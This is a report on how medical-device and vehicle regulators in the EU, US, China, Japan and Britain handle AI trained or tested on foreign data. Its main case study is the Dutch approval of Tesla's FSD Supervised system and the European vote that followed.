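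ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, requires developers to trace their data requirements back to safety requirements and to look for gaps in the data that could make the system unsafe. Every test must have criteria for passing and failing, and developers must report any conditions in which the system meets its requirements only partly. Hawkins applies the specification to a British car whose perception model is trained on German images. The developers remove foreign signs, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, and add artificial rain, fog and glare. People who took no part in development assemble the verification data, but no requirement in the example calls for images taken on British roads.

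## How medical device regulators treat foreign data

A company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a medical device, whereas reporting checklists are voluntary. Software that predicts deaths or reads X-rays usually counts as a medical device, so its maker may have to justify using foreign data in every market it enters.

### The EU's rule on geographical setting

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to official advice on the subject, these systems include most AI medical devices that a notified body, an independent organisation, must assess before sale.

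Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, though a developer can combine several data sets to achieve this. The Act uses "validation" as developers do, to mean tuning a model, so the independent check uses the testing data.

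Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires data sets to take into account the characteristics "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, but only to the extent that the intended purpose requires. "Take into account" is also a weak phrase, and a developer with American data might argue that the differences from Europe don't matter for a particular product. Under Article 10(2), the developer also has to address where the data came from, what they are assumed to represent, and any gaps that prevent compliance. Like AMLAS, Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for when foreign data become unacceptable.

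Under Article 42(1) of the EU AI Act, regulators must presume that a system complies with Article 10(4) if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting of use. The presumption does not cover the Act's separate accuracy requirement. A developer can still train on foreign data and comply with Article 10(4) by justifying the data in other ways.

The presumption depends on where the data came from, not on the model's results. Delphi-2M was trained on data from British volunteers, so Danish test data alone would not qualify it for the presumption in Denmark, however good the results. A model trained on old local records might qualify, although China-PAR showed how badly such a model can fit the same country twenty years later. An assessor could object that old records no longer reflect the setting, but the article does not mention the age of the records.

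### The 2026 amendment

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the wording of Articles 10(3), 10(4) and 42(1) and moves the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and education.

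Another provision could weaken the rule on geographical setting. A device already on sale before August 2028 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a model trained entirely on American patients could stay on the European market for years without having to meet the rule. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

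The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where the law on a type of product already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Those articles include Article 10, so the Commission could decide that device law already covers part of it. That decision will matter more to makers of medical AI than the new date.

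### Is the EU one setting?

The Act does not define "geographical setting". Manufacturers would like it to mean the whole EU, because one assessment gives access to the whole market and a member state can't normally block a device that has passed. The Act also ties the setting to the device's intended purpose, which the manufacturer writes. A manufacturer could define its intended patients as "adults in European hospitals", collect data in three countries and argue that it has covered the setting.

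The word "specific" suggests that data from one EU country may not be valid in another, and the medical evidence supports this. For the same smoker, SCORE2 estimates a ten-year cardiovascular risk more than twice as high in Romania as in France. A heart-risk model built on French and Spanish patients would badly underestimate the risk for Romanians, even though all three countries are in the EU.

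The most sensible reading is that the setting includes every place where the manufacturer intends the device to be used, and that the data must reflect the differences between those places that affect the device. A manufacturer could probably treat patients across the EU as one setting for software that finds broken wrists, but could not do so for a heart-risk model. The wrist software would still need images from the makes of scanner in use. Until a court, a standard or the Commission settles the interpretation, two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same product.

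### European law on clinical data from abroad

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, already applies to clinical models that qualify as medical devices. It covers evidence about the finished device, while Article 10 of the EU AI Act also covers the data used to build it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must have enough clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended under the normal conditions of its intended use. Clinical investigations must take place in an environment representative of normal use in the target patients.

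The EU's medical device regulation does not exclude foreign studies, and its introduction states the aim of making their results easier to accept when they follow international guidelines. The manufacturer still has to show that the foreign patients and their care were similar enough to those in the EU, which can be hard to judge. The American sepsis model performed much worse in Berlin, and an assessor with only the American results would have had little reason to expect that.

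MDCG (2025), a set of questions and answers from a group of national device authorities, explains that AI devices may come under both laws and that one notified body may assess them under both at once. A company could then use the same German or Polish test to answer the questions about clinical evidence and geographical setting.

### The American test for foreign data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit rule for premarket approval, its strictest procedure, used for the highest-risk devices. *Research conducted outside the United States*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the FDA to approve such a device on foreign clinical data alone if the data apply to the US population and US medical practice. The investigators must also have recognised competence, and the FDA must be able to treat the data as valid, with an on-site inspection if it considers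 one necessary.

The rule sets separate conditions for patients and medical practice, so a study can meet one and fail the other. A study from a country that ventilates fewer patients, as in the earlier example, could have patients similar to those in the US and still mislead American doctors.

The FDA can apply similar reasoning to drugs. *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that the agency objected to a trial of the cancer drug Tyvyt because it took place only in China and did not reflect the racial diversity of the United States. The agency also wanted a comparison with a similar drug approved in the US, a request that concerns medical practice.

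Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k), a shorter route than premarket approval, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The rule that foreign data must apply to the US population is a condition for premarket approval, but the FDA also scrutinizes foreign data in 510(k) submissions. *Acceptance of Medical Device Clinical Data*, a 2015 FDA draft guidance, described the agency's policy of accepting scientifically valid foreign data and the special considerations that apply to them. According to the National Law Review, one of these is how the study's participants differ from US patients in race, ethnicity, age and sex.

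Congress tried to make the FDA more open to foreign studies with a 2012 law that requires it to accept foreign data if the company shows that they are adequate under the applicable standards. But the FDA decides what is adequate, and Mullen (2015) warned in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance Regarding Use of OUS Clinical Data* that it "can be very picky" about studies done outside its own system for authorising trials.

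### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) applies these concerns to machine learning. It lists training data from outside the US as a possible source of bias, because demographics, medical practice or the standard of care may differ. These are almost the same differences as in the AMLAS example of American hospital data used in Britain.

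The FDA treats mixing data from different countries as a possible source of confounding. If a company took most of its cancer images from a foreign hospital and most of its healthy images from an American one, the model could score well by recognising the hospital, just as the network described earlier learns to recognise the machine used for the sickest patients. The agency points out that this error is hard to find if the test data contain the same pattern.

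It therefore recommends that companies first make sure the test data sufficiently represent the device's intended patients. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the company should name the sites and describe the patients and equipment. The labelling should give results by patient group, geographic site and data collection equipment. A purchaser abroad could use the label to look for results from hospitals like its own.

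The FDA's draft allows foreign training data but asks for a justification when the development and test data differ. A company could train a model on Korean patients and test it on American ones, as long as it explained the difference.

The document is still a draft almost two years after its release, and its recommendations would not be binding even in a final version. Finalising it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. It is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A final version could therefore appear by the autumn of 2027.

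### Adapting a device after approval

If a company finds its model inaccurate in a new country, changing it can itself require approval. The FDA lets companies include a plan for future modifications in their original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. A plan might cover new thresholds for each make of mammography machine.

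The AI Act has a similar arrangement. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the manufacturer foresaw it in the first assessment. A company that expects to recalibrate a heart-risk model for eastern Europe should therefore describe the recalibration in its original application. If it discovers the need only after Romanian doctors complain, it may have to go through the assessment again, which gives it a reason to leave the model as it is.

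### China, Japan and Britain

China's device regulator published guidelines in 2018 on accepting foreign clinical trial data. Applicants have to consider differences in review requirements, the people studied and trial conditions, such as hospital facilities and treatment guidelines. If a difference matters, the company can run an additional trial in China that addresses it instead of repeating the whole study. This makes sense when the company knows which difference matters, but the maker of a neural network often does not know.

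Japan also accepts foreign trials that met standards at least equal to its own, and its reviewers ask whether differences in patients or medical care affect the results. Japan has worked with the FDA since 2003 on Harmonization by Doing, a programme that encourages companies to run one trial for both countries. A joint trial includes Japanese patients from the start, so companies don't have to show afterwards that American results apply to them.

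Great Britain relies more on other regulators. It has continued to accept devices with the EU's CE mark since it left the EU, and in 2024 its regulator set out plans to use approvals from the US, Canada and Australia as well.

| Market | What the company must show about foreign data | What an approval from elsewhere is worth |
|---|---|---|
| EU | That the evidence fits the conditions of use, and from August 2028 that the data take the setting into account | It does not replace the EU assessment, but one EU assessment covers all member states |
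| United States | For premarket approval on foreign data alone, that they apply to US patients and practice | It does not replace FDA review |
| China | That differences in patients and trial conditions do not undermine the results | An imported device normally needs approval in its home country as well as in China |
| Japan | That the trial met equivalent standards and its results apply in Japan | It does not replace Japanese review of higher-risk devices |
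| Great Britain | Often nothing separate, if the device has a CE mark | A CE mark gives access to the market |

Reliance saves companies and regulators from repeating work that does not depend on the patients, such as checks on software quality and cybersecurity. But it does not establish local validity, because the FDA judges whether data apply to the population and medical practice of the US, not those of Britain. British hospitals would still have to check whether a model works for their own patients, as the Scottish breast-screening researchers did.

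### Where the data come from

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, found 56 medical AI studies whose American patients they could locate. Of these, 40 (71%) used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients. The FDA's rule on foreign data would not affect any of these studies, even though a model trained on patients in Boston may be poorly suited to rural Mississippi. PREVENT's calibration also varies across American health systems, so domestic data does not guarantee good local predictions.

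Clinical AI data is also concentrated internationally. Celi and colleagues (2022) examined 7,314 clinical AI papers published in 2019 in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*. More than half of the databases came from two countries, the US (40.8%) and China (13.7%). In most other countries, models are usually imported.

Both studies looked at research papers. Companies may use broader data for their products, but the public record makes this hard to check. Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Only 56% reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that there had been none. Among the devices with a study, 29% had results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. Companies may have given the FDA more than they published, but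 a hospital in another country sees only the published part, so it often can't tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

### Protection and access

The argument for requiring local data is that models can make errors their users can't see. Doctors in Ho Chi Minh City could not have known from the Covid-19 model's British results that it would flag most uninfected patients there. A regulator can demand a local test before anyone relies on the model, while a small clinic lacks the staff and bargaining power to do so. The requirement also gives companies a reason to collect data in countries that researchers have neglected.

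The argument against requiring a local study is that it costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. Suppose a study costs €300,000 and a company earns €2 for each scan its software reads. In a country with two million scans a year, the company recovers the cost in about four weeks. In a country with 30,000 scans a year, it needs five years, by which time it will probably have replaced the software. Many companies would not apply for approval in the smaller country, leaving patients there without the software. That may be worse than imperfect software if the country also lacks radiologists.

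WHO's advice to calibrate tuberculosis software locally suggests a compromise in which countries share the expensive evidence about whether a product works, and each pays only for calibration, the part that varies most between countries. This suits products that rank patients well everywhere, but CAD4TB did not rank them well in Tanzania.

Regulators can more easily justify requiring local test data than local training data. Google needed data from American women to show that its British-trained breast-screening model worked in the US. The FDA's draft follows this distinction more closely than Article 42 of the AI Act, which gives its presumption of compliance only to systems both trained and tested on data that reflect the setting where they will be used.

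The EU's single market solves the access problem for its smaller members, since a device approved on German and French evidence can be sold in Lithuania without separate approval. But Lithuania is one of the countries where SCORE2 was least accurate at ranking people by risk. Unless notified bodies interpret "geographical setting" strictly, Lithuanian hospitals will get the same products as German ones and have to test them on Lithuanian patients themselves.

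## How vehicle regulators treat foreign data

European authorities examine a car's design and grant it type approval before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards and can order a recall. American officials therefore don't ask in advance whether software trained on German streets works in Ohio, and may learn of a problem only from crashes.

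Under the ordinary EU rules, a manufacturer applies to one member state and the other 26 must accept the approval, so usually only one authority examines the evidence. This suits seat belts, which work the same way in every country. Driving software also has to cope with local signs, traffic law and pedestrians, so the evidence behind one approval must hold for roads that the authority never tested. The EU AI Act hardly changes this, because its data rules don't apply directly to vehicles, although the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

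A 1958 United Nations agreement extends mutual recognition beyond the EU. Its members, which include Britain and Japan, accept each other's approvals under the UN regulations they apply. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. Tesla's is the most disputed such system in Europe.

### Tesla's exemption

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive on city streets with the driver's hands off the wheel. EU rules allowed hands-free systems only on motorways, so Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation. According to the Finnish authority Traficom, applicants must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current rules require.

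An exemption takes longer than an ordinary approval to apply across the EU. It is valid at first only in the country that grants it, though other member states may choose to recognise it. It becomes valid throughout the EU if enough member states vote for it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. A vote for Tesla would also affect other carmakers. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171 itself.

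The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised system on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a review of more than 18 months. Staff spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km that cars had driven in Europe with the system. Its staff would have had to average 600 km/h to cover that distance in 3,000 hours, so most of the data must have come from Tesla's own driving. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics.

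RDW compared the test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system but met European safety rules. If it had used older cars, the benefits of better brakes and airbags would have looked like benefits of the software. RDW also stated that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. American results, good or bad, therefore can't simply replace European ones.

### The American statistics

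Tesla nevertheless gave American results to European regulators. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024. Soon after the Dutch approval, Tesla sent Swedish officials a presentation claiming that Teslas using the system travel over seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives.

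The comparison had three faults that would have mattered even in the US:

- Tesla counted only its crashes that set off an airbag, but the American figure included far less severe ones. If one crash in three set off an airbag, a Tesla with an average crash rate would look three times as safe as other cars.
- The average American vehicle is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features.
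- The estimate of lives saved assumed that a Tesla would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

*Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, accepted that the figures were open to question but told parliament that they "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment". The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, also said it relied on its own tests and did not use marketing claims or external statistics.

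The American figures may have had more influence in Greece. When the country announced in May that it aimed to approve the system, a regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a large drop in accidents. The ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data came from Tesla.

The difference between the American and European software also weakens some of the evidence against Tesla. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked RDW how it had dealt with two NHTSA investigations, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into a failure to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs the cameras. The red-light cases may not be good evidence about Europe, where signals are placed differently and the software differs. The glare problem is more likely to carry over if the European cars use the same cameras, because low sun affects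 a lens in the same way on both continents.

### What the European data can show

Tesla also produced a European study, which Reuters journalists examined in *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026). The study compared Tesla's professional drivers using the system with ordinary owners driving manually, so any difference could come from the drivers instead of the software. The test cars had also covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitute measures such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and infrequent use of the indicators.

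Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the method for Reuters. They considered hard braking a better substitute than honking or indicator use, but said its link to crash rates is not well established. All seven said the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. The study used European roads, but it measured something other than what Tesla claimed.

The distance driven limits what any such study can prove. By June, about 40,000 cars with the system had covered some 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. By the rule used earlier for pedestrian encounters, 24 million km without an event shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 8 million km. Roughly five people die on Dutch roads per billion vehicle-kilometres, or one per 200 million km, so the Dutch record doesn't rule out a death rate 20 times that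 of ordinary driving. Showing that the system causes no more deaths than ordinary driving would take about 600 million km without a death. RDW also doesn't define a "relevant" incident, and the record reflects the drivers' corrections as well as the software.

Tesla published more data in September, in a dashboard that it called "one of the key pieces of evidence" behind the Dutch approval, Reuters reported. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the main claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million km driven by ordinary customers in five countries. This is a much larger sample, but customers choose when to switch the system on and may do so mostly on easy roads. Tesla reduced this problem by making separate comparisons for four classes of road, from highways to local streets.

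Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard also describes tests on fixed routes in six large European cities. Its fleet studies break down results by road class, by period, and by whether the system or a person was driving, but not by country. A pooled figure can hide a country where the system does badly. In the invented example below, people driving without the system crash once per 1.5 million km in both countries.

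| | Distance with the system | Crashes with the system | Crashes expected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 million km | 30 | 60 |
| Country B | 10 million km | 10 | 6.7 |
| Both | 100 million km | 40 | 66.7 |

The pooled result favours the system by a wide margin, although the system makes driving in country B more dangerous. A regulator in country B needs results from its own country, or at least from one with similar roads. Finland's regulator, for example, observed that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but worried about steep, winding roads, which are rare in the Netherlands.

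### Secrecy and recognition

Six days after the approval, ETSC asked RDW whether it had tested the system in other member states and how it had verified equal safety across the EU, "given differing road environments and traffic conditions". It also asked RDW to publish the evidence. In its June explanation, RDW said that the test vehicles had driven in Europe, but did not name the countries or give any results.

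RDW says it has to protect commercially sensitive information. Tesla asked in 2025 for an assurance that RDW would "never" release one document, according to emails in Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. RDW told Reuters it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why details of the tests and Tesla's performance couldn't be public.

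RDW also changed its conclusion without publishing an explanation. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it called it "at least as safe". The weaker June statement is closer to the legal test of equivalence, but neither statement includes a number that another country could check.

Other regulators see more of the data than the public does. The Norwegian roads authority reviewed data from the Dutch assessment and told drivers that Tesla's statistics make the cars look safer than those data do. Even so, the regulators depend heavily on one review, and any gap in it would carry over to every country that recognises the approval. Tesla also tried to influence that review. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that the company pushed RDW to scale it back and objected to a bill of €365,000.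 RDW says that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence.

Sweden objected mainly to a feature of Tesla's supervised self-driving system, not to the data. The feature, called "speed offset", lets the driver set the system to exceed the speed limit, originally by up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration, in a letter of 30 April, recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the feature. More Swedish test data would not have answered the objection, because the feature was working as Tesla had designed it.

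Estonian and Danish officials justified recognising the approval by saying that the driver remains responsible, including for obeying speed limits. This makes foreign data less of a concern, since a driver in Tallinn knows Estonian roads even if the software was developed with data from elsewhere. But this works only if drivers pay attention and can take over in time. ETSC's letter cites a finding by American accident investigators that drivers' over-reliance on such systems contributed to two fatal crashes. France's objections included weak driver monitoring and speeding.

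By 12 June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised the Dutch approval, according to ETSC's *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026). The Czech Republic followed by October and Italy, the most populous so far, by late November. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* puts the total at twelve in early December. In September, months after Belgium had allowed the system on its roads, a Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits.

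### The vote in December

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), the committee held no vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission then moved a meeting planned for 1 December to 15 December, when a vote is possible. Recognising the approval does not commit a country to voting for it. Estonia, for example, had let the system onto its own roads but was still undecided in June.

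Germany and France have about a third of the EU's population, so Tesla could hardly win EU approval without both. Germany's transport minister backed a fast approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France first said it would oppose the system as it stood, then said in September that it would run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

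By then Tesla had made concessions, cutting the maximum speed offset to 10% and renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi adds that the offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. None of these changes concerns how well the software interprets French or Swedish roads. France did ask for closer monitoring of the system in the country and a quick response to feedback from French drivers, but this would produce local evidence only after the approval.

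The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, already requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. Monthly reports can reveal a local problem within weeks if they are broken down by country. If the EU vote fails, the Dutch approval and those based on it will lapse after six months.

### The UN rules for automated driving

Regulation 171 assumes that a driver is watching. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, for systems that drive without human supervision. They require a manufacturer to present a safety case, define the system's operational design domain, ensure that the vehicle complies with local traffic rules, and monitor it after release.

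The duty to comply with local traffic rules is the most specific of the four for a car that crosses borders. It has a precedent in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which requires an active system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it is operating. A design domain of "urban roads up to 50 km/h in daylight" fits Utrecht and Naples equally well, so a manufacturer could easily test the system only in Utrecht. To comply with local law, however, the manufacturer must find out what a flashing green light means in Austria, or whether a car may turn right on red.

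Traffic law covers only some of the differences between countries, however. It does not cover how long pedestrians wait at the kerb, what they wear, or how large the cars are. A detector can fail on any of these even if the car's software has every traffic rule right, so the safety case has to address them. A manufacturer with good evidence for only two countries could limit the design domain to those two, but the car would then have to recognise the border and stop driving itself there.

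Only Regulation 185 carries mutual recognition, because it belongs to the 1958 agreement. The global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the US and China. A country that votes for such a regulation must start its own process to adopt it, but does not have to accept other countries' approvals.

| Route | Where a decision is valid | Who examines the evidence before sale |
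|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EU type approval | All 27 member states | One national authority |
| EU exemption under Article 39 | The approving state and any that recognise it, then the whole EU after a vote | One national authority, then the other states as far as they choose |
| UN Regulation 171 or 185 | Every country that applies the regulation | One national authority |
| Global technical regulation | Nowhere automatically | Depends on each country's own law |
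| US self-certification | United States | The manufacturer |

Regulation 185 gives a single authority a harder task than RDW had with Tesla, because no driver will be there to make up for software that doesn't know the local roads. The authority may also have to judge whether a car obeys traffic laws that its own staff have never had to apply. Waymo could offer its 170 million driverless miles in the US as evidence in a European safety case. Those miles would show that its cars can avoid collisions on American streets, but not that they give way correctly at an unmarked German junction, where the driver from the right normally goes first.

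Approval of a vehicle doesn't give a company permission to run a driverless taxi service with it. Each country decides under its own law whether and where cars may operate without a driver. A country that doubts the foreign evidence can therefore accept the vehicle but require local tests before it lets the service start.
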